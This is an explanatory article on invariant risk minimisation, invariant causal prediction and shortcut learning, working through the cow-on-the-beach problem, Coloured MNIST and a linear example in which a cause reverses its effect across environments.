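# Learning invariant mechanisms across environments, and what to do when a cause reverses its effect

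## Environments, mechanisms and a cause that changes sign

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that uses data from several sources to decide which relationships a model should rely on. A model here is a rule that predicts one quantity (the label) from others (the inputs). Developers fit it to examples with known labels and then use it on new cases, often from a place or year not covered by the examples, where only some of the relationships in the training data still hold. The hope is that a relationship that is the same in every source is probably causal, and that causal relationships carry over to new places. This hope fails when a genuine cause of the label raises it in one place and lowers it in another, because the causal relationship then differs between sources.

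### The cow on the beach

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network can reach a low error on these pictures by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

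Real systems have failed in much this way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The paper's test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, is stronger evidence than a few photographs. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest made errors on 19% of new pictures from those locations, and on 41% of pictures of the same species from locations outside the training set.

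Vision models have improved a great deal since 2018, and the effect has shrunk but not disappeared. A current model will usually find the cow on the beach, but less reliably than the cow in the field. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of objects in usual company (a skateboard with a person) and unusual company (a skateboard with a cat). Across five families of models, including multimodal language models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower in unusual company. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it, and more training data did not narrow it. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on cut-out objects pasted onto backgrounds that matched them to varying degrees. All 35 became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst.

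Grass is a shortcut in these examples, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without causing it, and that may stop predicting it elsewhere. Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the hospital alone predicted pneumonia fairly well.

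Shortcuts contain information, which is why models pick them up. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points from the original photographs. When they left only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13% of the time, in a test with about a thousand categories.

### Environments, pooled training and risk

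An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country, a period or an experimental condition. Machine-learning practitioners often discard the record of which environment each case came from. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. After the shuffle, nobody can tell whether a pattern held for every writer or only some.

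Pooled training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the boundaries in the same way. It fits one model to all the data together by minimising the average error, which can favour a shortcut. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the cow and camel problem in which the background matches the animal (cows on grass, camels on sand) 95% of the time in one environment and 70% of the time in another. For illustration, suppose the network can read the animal's body shape correctly 80% of the time in both. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the background gives the right answer in 82.5% of the pooled cases and the shape in 80%, so pooled training selects the background if the model can use only one of them.

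The risk of a model in an environment is its expected loss there, which is the average penalty for its errors over all the cases the environment could produce. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. The background rule then has a risk of 5% in the first environment and 30% in the second, while the shape rule has a risk of 20% in both. If a third environment has every cow on sand and every camel on grass, the shape rule still has a risk of 20% there, but the background rule is wrong every time.

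The worst-case risk of a model f is its highest risk across environments, max_e R^e(f), where R^e(f) is the risk of f in environment e. It is 100% for the background rule and 20% for the shape rule.

Worst-case risk depends on which environments the maximum covers. Arjovsky and colleagues include every condition that could arise, whether or not anyone has observed it, even environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. This makes worst-case risk a demanding standard, and Gu and colleagues object to the accuracy it can sacrifice. A model that ignores the background is the best choice where the background always misleads. Wherever the background matches the animal more than half the time, the same model may predict worse than one that uses it. We cannot tell from training data in the first two environments how likely the third one is.

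### Three kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the distribution a model was fitted to and the distribution it later meets. Shifts differ in which mechanisms have changed. A mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes, including the size and sign of each cause's effect. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) represent a mechanism as the probability distribution of a variable given its direct causes. On their account, environments arise when a few mechanisms change and the rest stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains why: mechanisms are separate parts of the world, so a small change in the data does not usually involve all of them at once.

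In the mildest case, which statisticians call covariate shift, only the inputs change. For example, a new camera takes darker pictures, or the cows on the next farm are brown. In the notation of *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, while the distribution of the label given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. The correct rule still holds, but a model may never have learned how it applies to the new inputs.

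The link between a shortcut and the label can also change. The share of cows on grass might fall from 95% to 70%, or to zero, while what makes an animal a cow stays the same. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) call this correlation shift and distinguish it from diversity shift, in which the new data contain features absent from the training data. They estimated the amount of each in a range of standard test datasets and found that most contained mainly one or the other. The camera-trap pictures, on which error rose from 19% to 41%, belong with diversity shift. The new locations mostly had scenery that was unfamiliar to the classifier, and less often familiar scenery that now went with a different animal. But scenery can't fully explain the rise in error. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, errors fell to 8% at known locations and 20% at new ones, so the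 error rate still more than doubled.

Finally, the mechanism that produces the label can change, so that the same causes act differently. Researchers call this concept shift or concept drift. The scheme of Ye and colleagues excludes it, because they assume that training and test data share one labelling rule and that the effect of the causes on the label is "stable at all times". This assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a cow is labelled a cow in every country, but much less so for records of people. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that in tabular data, such as census tables of income or insurance coverage, the relation between inputs and label often changes from place to place because the tables leave out variables that matter.

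Invariance methods generally assume that environments may alter anything except the equation that produces the label, an assumption *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) states explicitly. Under this assumption, if the relationship between some variables and the label differs between environments, those variables cannot be the full set of direct causes, so a method can safely treat variation as a warning sign. Without the assumption, variation is ambiguous, because P(Y | X) can change either when a shortcut's link to the label changes or when a cause's effect does. A method that responds by dropping the variable may then remove part of what produces the label, rather than a shortcut that never did.

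### An example with one reversing cause

The most extreme change of mechanism is a sign reversal, in which a cause that raises the outcome in one environment lowers it in another. For example, Turney observed in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early attempt to classify reviews automatically, that "unpredictable" is a complaint in a car review ("unpredictable steering") but can be praise in a film review ("unpredictable plot"). If the label is the verdict a reader takes from the text, the word helps cause the verdict in both kinds of review, but with opposite effects.

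Turney solved this by scoring pairs of words, so that the neighbouring word supplied the context. In statistical terms, the subject of the review is a moderator, a variable that determines the size or sign of another variable's effect. A model that has the moderator as an input can apply a single rule to both cars and films. The problem arises when the model's only input is the word.

A small linear model captures the problem and is simple enough to work through by hand:

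y = x1 + c·x2 + noise

x3 = y + noise

Here y is the label, and x1, x2 and x3 are the inputs a model may use. The inputs x1 and x2 and the two noise terms are mutually independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others, and the model does not observe it.

The first input, x1, is a stable cause. Raising it by one unit raises y by one unit in every environment. In the review setting, it might be a word like "excellent". The second, x2, is the cause whose effect reverses, like "unpredictable". The third, x3, is an effect of the label, such as the number of readers who buy the product after reading the review. An analyst can use that number to help infer the verdict, even though it didn't cause the verdict.

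Risk in this example is mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and label. A model that predicts x1 + x2 has a risk of 1 where c is +1, because the only error left is the noise in y. Where c is −1, its error is −2·x2 plus the noise, so its risk is 4 + 1 = 5. A model that always predicts 0 has a risk of 3 in every environment, because the variance of y is 3. The first model has learned the exact causal rule of one environment, but in the other it does worse than always predicting 0.

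The example adapts one from *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023), which added the reversing cause to a simpler model by Arjovsky and colleagues. In the paper's version, the variances of x1, x2 and the noise in y also change between environments. All three equal a number σ², while the noise in x3 always has variance 1. This makes x3 an unreliable predictor, because the best linear prediction of y from x3 alone is x3 multiplied by 3σ²/(3σ² + 1), which depends on the environment. With σ² = 4 the multiplier is about 0.92, and with σ² = 0.1 it is about 0.23, because y then varies so little that most of the variation in x3 is noise. A model that learned the multiplier 0.92 in the first environment would have a risk of about 0.85 in the second, where always predicting 0 gives a risk of 0.3.

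Nothing about the way y produces x3 has changed between those two environments. Perry and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a pair of variables, one of which causes the other: if the distribution of the cause changes, so does the relation that runs backwards from effect to cause. (The proof assumes that no exact coincidence cancels the change.)

When every variance is 1, the multiplier on x3 is 3/4 whether c is +1 or −1, since the variance of y is 3 either way. x3 then looks stable although it causes nothing, and a method that searches for stable relationships has no basis for rejecting it. More generally, as Patel's analysis notes, such a search excludes an effect of the label only if the environments differ in a way that changes its relation to the label. Equal variances are convenient for studying x2 on its own, but any claim about a method's ability to discard x3 requires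 the version in which the variances differ.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do with a variable like x2. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to keep only what is invariant, which means using x1 and dropping x2. A second approach is to pool data from a large and varied collection of environments and rely on ordinary training to find weights that work well enough. Partial invariance requires a variable's effect to stay the same only within a chosen group of environments, such as those where c is +1, so x2 counts as stable within that group. The last approach is to let the model depend on the environment, with a weight of +1 on x2 in some environments and −1 in others, provided there is some way to tell which kind a new environment is.

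## The case for keeping only what holds in every environment

Supporters of invariance start from the record of where each example came from, which Arjovsky and colleagues treat as evidence of which relationships are stable. In the two-environment version of the cow and camel problem, the background matched the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, while the features that identify a cow presumably stayed the same. A developer who keeps the two sets of photographs separate can measure this difference and stop using the background as a predictor.

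In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) states the principle this way: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, compares this to the way people check facts. If a language model's training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model will assign that statement a high probability. A person would ask whether encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers agree, and would dismiss a claim that only one source made, however large the source. Arjovsky and colleagues think science often works this way. The same equations describe Newton's apple and the planets, which is a reason to expect them to hold where nobody has looked.

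### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure four years before IRM. They assume that the label is the same linear combination of its direct causes in every environment, plus noise that is independent of those causes and has the same distribution everywhere, but they allow anything else to change.

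The procedure tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the distribution of the label given that subset is the same in all environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The first predicts the labels in each environment from a regression fitted to all the others, and rejects the subset if the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

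The running example shows how this works when no cause reverses, so c is +1 everywhere. In environment A, every variance is 1. In environment B, x1 and x2 have variance 4, and the two noise terms still have variance 1. There are eight subsets to test, including the empty one.

| Subset | Quantity compared | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of y | 3 | 9 | fails |
| x1 | leftover variance | 2 | 5 | fails |
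| x2 | leftover variance | 2 | 5 | fails |
| x3 | weight on x3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | fails |
| x1, x3 | weight on x3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | fails |
| x2, x3 | weight on x3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | fails |
| x1, x2 | weights; leftover variance | 1, 1; 1 | 1, 1; 1 | passes |
| x1, x2, x3 | weights; leftover variance | 0.5 each; 0.5 | 0.5 each; 0.5 | passes |

The full set passes even though x3 is an effect of the label y, because y produces x3 in the same way in both environments. But x1 and x2 also pass without x3, so x3 is not in every passing subset, and the procedure correctly returns only x1 and x2.

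Keeping only the variables that appear in every passing subset also limits false positives. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable subset, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, any variable that appears in every passing subset must belong to it. So at least 95% of the time, every variable the procedure returns is a direct cause. This holds even when the environments are uninformative, but the procedure may then return few causes or none. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the procedure returns no causes.

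Peters and colleagues illustrate the method with experiments in which biologists knocked out genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset of predictors failed the invariance test. The difference was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity, although neither gene was knocked out.

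Patel has since shown that, if the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, and adding a variable that is not an effect of the label keeps the set invariant. In simulations with eight inputs, Patel's test accepted sets with one such extra variable 92% to 100% of the time. To differ enough, the environments must change how the label's effects arise, or subsets that include an effect can pass, as the full set did above. They must also shift each of the causes, or subsets that omit a cause can pass.

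The simulations also showed that the invariance test can be unreliable. Patel counted how often various tests rejected the true causes when the nominal rate was 5%. With linear mechanisms, two natural designs rejected them 49% and 100% of the time. The design Patel adopted rejected them 6% to 9% of the time across three kinds of mechanism. Testing is difficult because the large differences between environments that make invariance informative also move the data into different regions, where a change in the inputs can look like a change in the mechanism.

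A more basic limit on the search is that every additional input doubles the number of subsets, so twenty inputs already give more than a million. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for such data, where a model has to construct the relevant variables before it can test them.

### Two noise levels and three regressions

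Their Example 1 is the running example without the reversing cause. In the same letters, x1 has variance σ², y is x1 plus noise of variance σ², and x3 is y plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. An analyst can predict y from x1, from x3 or from both, with these results:

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
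|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x3 only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.091 on x1, 0.909 on x3 | 0.048 on x1, 0.952 on x3 |

Only the regression on x1, the cause, has the same weight in both environments. When the regression includes x3, the weights depend on σ², which differs between environments. The prediction is x3 · σ²/(σ² + 1/2) with x3 alone, and x1/(σ² + 1) + x3 · σ²/(σ² + 1) with both variables.

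The stable rule, which predicts y = x1, has a higher risk in the training environments than a rule fitted to the pooled data. Its risk is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, because all the noise in y remains. Pooling equal amounts of data from each gives the rule x1/16 + 15·x3/16, with risks of 0.92 and 0.96. The stable rule is better in new environments where y has little noise. With σ² = 0.1, its risk is 0.1, against 0.88 for the pooled rule. It is also better when something interferes with x3. If a broken sensor always reports x3 as a million, the pooled rule's predictions are wrong by more than 900,000, while the stable rule is unaffected. But as long as x3 works as it did in training, the pooled rule is better whenever σ² is above about 0.88.

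Arjovsky and colleagues show that several other methods miss the stable rule here. They prove that minimising the risk in the worst training environment amounts to pooled training with different weights on the environments, so this method still relies on x3. Invariant causal prediction, as Peters and colleagues formulated it, rejects even the true cause, because the leftover variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

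### The two-level objective

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. In a network that classifies animals, Φ might reduce a photograph to the shape of the animal, and w might map shapes to names. Φ is invariant if some single w is the best possible predictor on top of it in every environment at once. IRM looks for the most accurate model that satisfies this condition:

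minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for any one Φ requires a separate optimisation in each environment.

Under squared error, a representation Φ is invariant exactly when cases with the same features have the same expected label in every environment where those features occur. This is because the best prediction for cases with features h is their average label, E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h]. If one w is the best in two environments, it must equal this average in both, so the averages agree for every h that occurs in both. Conversely, if the averages agree, the w that returns them is the best in both. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the same reasoning applies to the probability of each class. Lopez-Paz writes this as Y ⊥ E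 | Φ(X), meaning that once the features are known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

IRM's constraint is weaker than that of Peters and colleagues, who require the whole distribution of the errors to match across environments. It lets the amount of noise vary, so x1 in Example 1 can satisfy it. Features that carry no information can also satisfy it. If Φ returns 0 for every input, the constraint holds whenever the average label is the same in every environment. IRM avoids this solution because it also minimises the risk.

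### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

It is hard to train a neural network on a two-level problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1. They first replace the constraint with a penalty, making the objective the total risk plus λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. The developer uses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

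An obvious measure is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best predictor, which for linear regression is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. But this distance can be discontinuous. In Example 1, take the features x1 and k·x3, with weights 1 and 0. At k = 0 the representation has dropped x3 and the penalty is zero. At k = 0.001, the best weight on the second feature is about 900, because it has to offset the tiny k, so the penalty is enormous. Moving k gradually towards 0 in training would therefore raise the penalty until k reached 0. Multiplying through by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the inverse and gives ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖², which is zero for the same w but falls smoothly as k approaches 0.

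Halving a model's features and doubling w leaves its predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this would make any model look invariant. Fixing w in advance prevents this without limiting the model's predictions, because Φ can absorb any rescaling. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models w can be the number 1, so Φ produces the prediction directly.

When w is a single number, the penalty for squared error is proportional to the square of a derivative, that of the risk with respect to w at w = 1. Other losses have such a derivative too, so the formula extends to classification:

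minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The derivative measures whether scaling all the model's predictions slightly up or down would reduce its error in a given environment. If scaling would help in any environment, the training objective adds a penalty.

In Example 1 the penalty picks out the right rule. For a prediction a·x1 + b·x3, the derivative is zero when

σ² · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0.

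This condition can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b is 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Predicting x1 is better than always predicting 0, which has twice the risk. The pooled rule does not satisfy the condition because its derivative is about +0.59 in the first environment, where its predictions are slightly too large, and −0.59 in the second, where they are slightly too small.

### The guarantee and its assumption

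Supporters of IRM promise good worst-case performance over a defined set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment to change the inputs in any way, including how the label's effects arise, and to change the amount of noise in the label within a finite range. It may not change the expected label given its direct causes. They state that a predictor is invariant across this whole set if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes alone.

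Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues restate the guarantee for linear regression in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If there are more than twice as many training environments as inputs, and the environments are varied enough, the risk of IRM's solution never exceeds the largest noise variance allowed in the set of environments. No model that predicts from the causes alone can guarantee a lower risk, even if it uses the true equation.

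This argument depends on the ban on changing the label's own equation. Arjovsky and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that prediction is impossible if that equation can change arbitrarily. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point about classification, where a new environment could reverse every answer a model gives. But the equation can also change in limited ways. A cause that reverses its effect breaks the assumption, so the guarantee does not cover it and IRM drops the cause.

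### Coloured MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM is an experiment from the original 2019 paper in which a shortcut reverses at test time. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST images of handwritten digits and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that identifies every digit correctly is right about the label only 75% of the time. Finally, they paired each label with a colour, red or green, and coloured the images so that colour matched label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

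| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Pooled training learned to predict from colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours reversed. IRMv1 was not told to ignore colour, yet it came within about six points of a model given no colour information. Colour is an effect of the label here, so the rule that connects shape to label never changes, as the guarantee requires.

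The 66.9% figure is flattering because the IRM network's settings were chosen using the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown environment could not do. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the settings came from a random search that picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all the environments, including the test environment. When they repeated the experiment a hundred times with random settings and squared loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat pooled training on test loss. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, the resulting model did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0.

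### How many environments are enough?

Coloured MNIST has one shortcut and two environments. Most real problems have many more shortcuts, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the number of shortcuts matters even when the label's mechanism is perfectly stable. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that varies across environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, or the same number, some predictor that uses shortcuts satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower risk than the right one, so IRM selects it.

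Unstable features can add up to a stable one. Suppose shortcut A has a strength of 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while shortcut B has strengths of 2 and 1. Neither is stable, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both environments. A third environment in which both shortcuts have a strength of 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because its strength there would be 2. But a third shortcut would allow a new combination that looks stable in all three.

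Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their own requirement pessimistic, since it grows with the number of inputs, and said that two environments were often enough in practice. Example 1 and Coloured MNIST support them, but each has only one shortcut to eliminate. Kamath and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism. They consider problems with a finite number of possible inputs, where the probabilities vary smoothly (as analytic functions) with some underlying parameter. For almost any choice of two or more training environments, a representation that is invariant in those environments is invariant in every environment. This is compatible with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, whereas features that can mix in any proportion can be combined to fit the particular training environments. The optimistic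 result applies to the original IRM constraint. For the version with a single number w, the proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more severe result for non-linear models. They construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and the pooled rule everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost all the training data lie close to the centres of their environments, so this predictor looks almost perfectly invariant and its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a moderately different environment, nearly all cases fall outside the regions around those centres, so the predictor applies the pooled rule to them. If the shortcuts are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong on more than 97% of cases.

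This proves that a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so a model can in effect memorise which region it is in. The result still shows that a low penalty in training guarantees nothing about distant environments, which IRM is meant to handle.

### What the penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a simple case in which IRM and IRMv1 give different results. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two binary inputs, the digit's class and its colour. In their example, the digit's class matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

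| Method | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Original IRM constraint | 0.18 |
| Pooled training | 0.28 |
| IRM with w a single number | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

So the practical form of IRM did worse than making no attempt at invariance. The original constraint compares the average label for each value of the features. The penalty reduces each environment to one number, in which errors on different inputs can cancel. Kamath and colleagues looked at solutions with the same symmetry as the problem and found four with zero penalty in every environment. Only two are invariant, one that predicts from the digit and one that always predicts 0. The other two use colour, and one of them has the lowest training risk of the four.

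Adding any number of environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time does not change which predictor is chosen. Raising λ makes things worse because the model then relies more on colour. However, all the trained predictors in this example give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence. With the numbers of the original Coloured MNIST, where colour is the stronger signal, the single-number version finds the right predictor.

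Because of sampling error, two finite samples almost never show exactly the same relationship, even when the underlying rule is identical. A strict constraint may therefore rule out every predictor except the one that always predicts 0. Kamath and colleagues demonstrated this by shifting the probabilities in a solvable problem by half a percentage point or less. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such errors, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

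A truly invariant predictor can also be the wrong one. In another of their examples, two inputs each support an invariant rule. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second rule's loss varies from just under 0.46 to 0.50. If the second rule's loss is near its minimum in all the training environments, IRM selects that rule, even though its worst-case loss is higher. The difference is small here, but IRM can't rule out this kind of error because its constraint fixes the average label and lets the risk vary.

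### Repairs

Several researchers responded to the early criticism by proposing new penalties, such as one on the variance of the risk across environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their theorems to these penalties and found the same failures.

Ahuja and colleagues based their repair on the observation that Coloured MNIST is unusual. Its makers flipped some labels before choosing the colours, so colour contains information about the label that shape lacks. In most datasets labelled by people, shape contains all the information about the label, because the annotators looked at the animal and ignored the grass. When researchers coloured the digits without flipping any labels, IRM failed just as pooled training did.

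Ahuja and colleagues explain this with a small example in which the stable feature determines the label completely. A classifier that puts a weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0.5 on the shortcut makes no errors in any training environment, and neither does one that ignores the shortcut. Both are the best possible in every training environment, so both satisfy the constraint, and even infinitely many such environments would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the shortcut takes a value outside its training range, such as a colour more intense than any in the training data.

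Their solution adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation retains about the input. Between two equally accurate classifiers, it favours the one that discards the shortcut. They prove that for linear classification the combination works whether or not the stable features determine the label, provided new environments contain only values of the stable features that occurred in training. Without that condition, no algorithm can guarantee success at classification, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify points outside it differently. When the stable features determine the label, pooled training with a bottleneck also succeeds, so the bottleneck is enough without invariance. Invariance matters when the stable features do not determine the label, because shortcuts then contain extra information about it.

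### Tests in 2026

Patel's simulations include a hard test of whether IRMv1 can find causes, with five environments and 1,000 inputs, only four of which are direct causes. With a sample size of 2,000, linear invariant causal prediction found half the causes on average and selected no false ones. The lasso, a standard regression method that selects variables, found all four causes in the pooled data but added six false ones. A linear version of IRMv1 selected four variables, none of them a direct cause in any of the eight runs. IRMv1 is a method for prediction rather than for listing causes, but its supporters justify its predictions by saying that it finds the causes.

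IRMv1 does much better when there are few shortcuts and the environments expose them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts by inserting a word that depended on the label, by having a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted word, or by keeping mainly texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label. Each shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test. For every model, they trained only a final linear layer on top of the same frozen language model, DistilBERT.

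IRMv1 beat pooled training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On book reviews with an inserted word, accuracy rose from 12% to 67%. On data that resembled the training environments, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points. A small difference between the environments was often enough for an improvement, though larger differences tended to help more. IRMv1 relies on these differences, so it does no better than pooled training when the environments are identical.

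The same paper also tests a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. Bias in Bios is a collection of 397,000 short biographies in which gender is correlated with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues took ten pairs of professions and sampled the biographies so that people had the gender typical of their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the labels. Average accuracy was 43% for pooled training and 79% for IRMv1, which was better on every pair. IRMv1 helped most when the professions were similar, because the text then contains few other clues and pooled training relies on gender. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

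In a final test, the researchers used a shortcut that carried meaning. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A model trained on the pooled data classified 87% of reviews correctly when the name matched the verdict and 57% when it did not. IRMv1 with a strong penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 73% and 67%, but its accuracy on reviews with no added name fell from 76% to 72%. A weaker penalty slightly improved accuracy over the whole test set, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but most of the dependence on names remained.

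In all these text experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which it varied. Developers usually have only the divisions already in their data, such as genre or year, and the shortcut may not vary across these. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is no recipe for choosing environments and that the evidence for IRM over pooled training has been limited, partly because a single label per example gives so little information about the rule behind it. Lopez-Paz still defends the principle and now proposes applying it to language models when they are used, by testing whether their answers stay the same as the circumstances change.

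## Why one shared set of weights fails when a cause reverses

In the problems where IRM succeeded, shortcuts changed between environments while the causes of the label kept their effects. The running example breaks this pattern, because the effect of x2 on y is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. To study the reversal on its own, suppose that a model may use only x1 and x2, both genuine causes. It predicts a·x1 + b·x2, and training chooses the weights a and b. In an environment where the effect of x2 is c, the risk is

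R = (1 − a)² + (c − b)² + 1.

The first two terms are the risk added by wrong weights, and the 1 is the noise in y. Weights of (1, 1) reduce the risk to 1 where c is +1, but reducing it to 1 where c is −1 takes weights of (1, −1), so no single pair of weights works in both cases.

### What the IRM constraint leaves

The IRM constraint is weaker than a demand for the best weights in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when the representation and the predictor on top of it are both linear, a weight vector v satisfies the constraint exactly when

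v·∇R(v) = 0 in every environment.

Here ∇R(v) is the gradient, which lists how fast the risk rises with each weight. Its product with v is the derivative that IRMv1 penalises.

In the example, v is (a, b) and the gradient is (2(a − 1), 2(b − c)). Dividing by 2 turns the condition into

a(a − 1) + b(b − c) = 0.

This becomes a(a − 1) + b² − b = 0 where c is +1, and a(a − 1) + b² + b = 0 where c is −1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b = 0, so the weight on x2 has to be zero. The weight on x1 can then be 0 or 1, and IRM selects 1 because that gives a lower risk.

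Plotted with a and b as the axes, each condition is a circle. One diameter runs from the origin to that environment's best weights, which are (1, 1) in the first environment and (1, −1) in the second. The circles cross only at (0, 0) and (1, 0).

The same subtraction works for any two values of c. If the values differ at all, b must be zero, so the constraint excludes x2 whether its effect reverses or only changes slightly.

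| Weights on x1 and x2 | Risk where c = +1 | Risk where c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| IRM: (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct for c = +1: (1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Correct for c = −1: (1, −1) | 5 | 1 |
| Pooled, nine environments with +1 and one with −1: (1, 0.8) | 1.04 | 4.24 |
| Always predicting 0: (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |

IRM has the same risk in every environment, twice that of a model with the right sign. Pooled training on ten environments of equal size gives x2 a weight equal to its average effect, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The pooled model is nearly perfect in the nine majority environments, and its average risk over all ten is 1.36, but in the reversed environment it does worse than always predicting 0.

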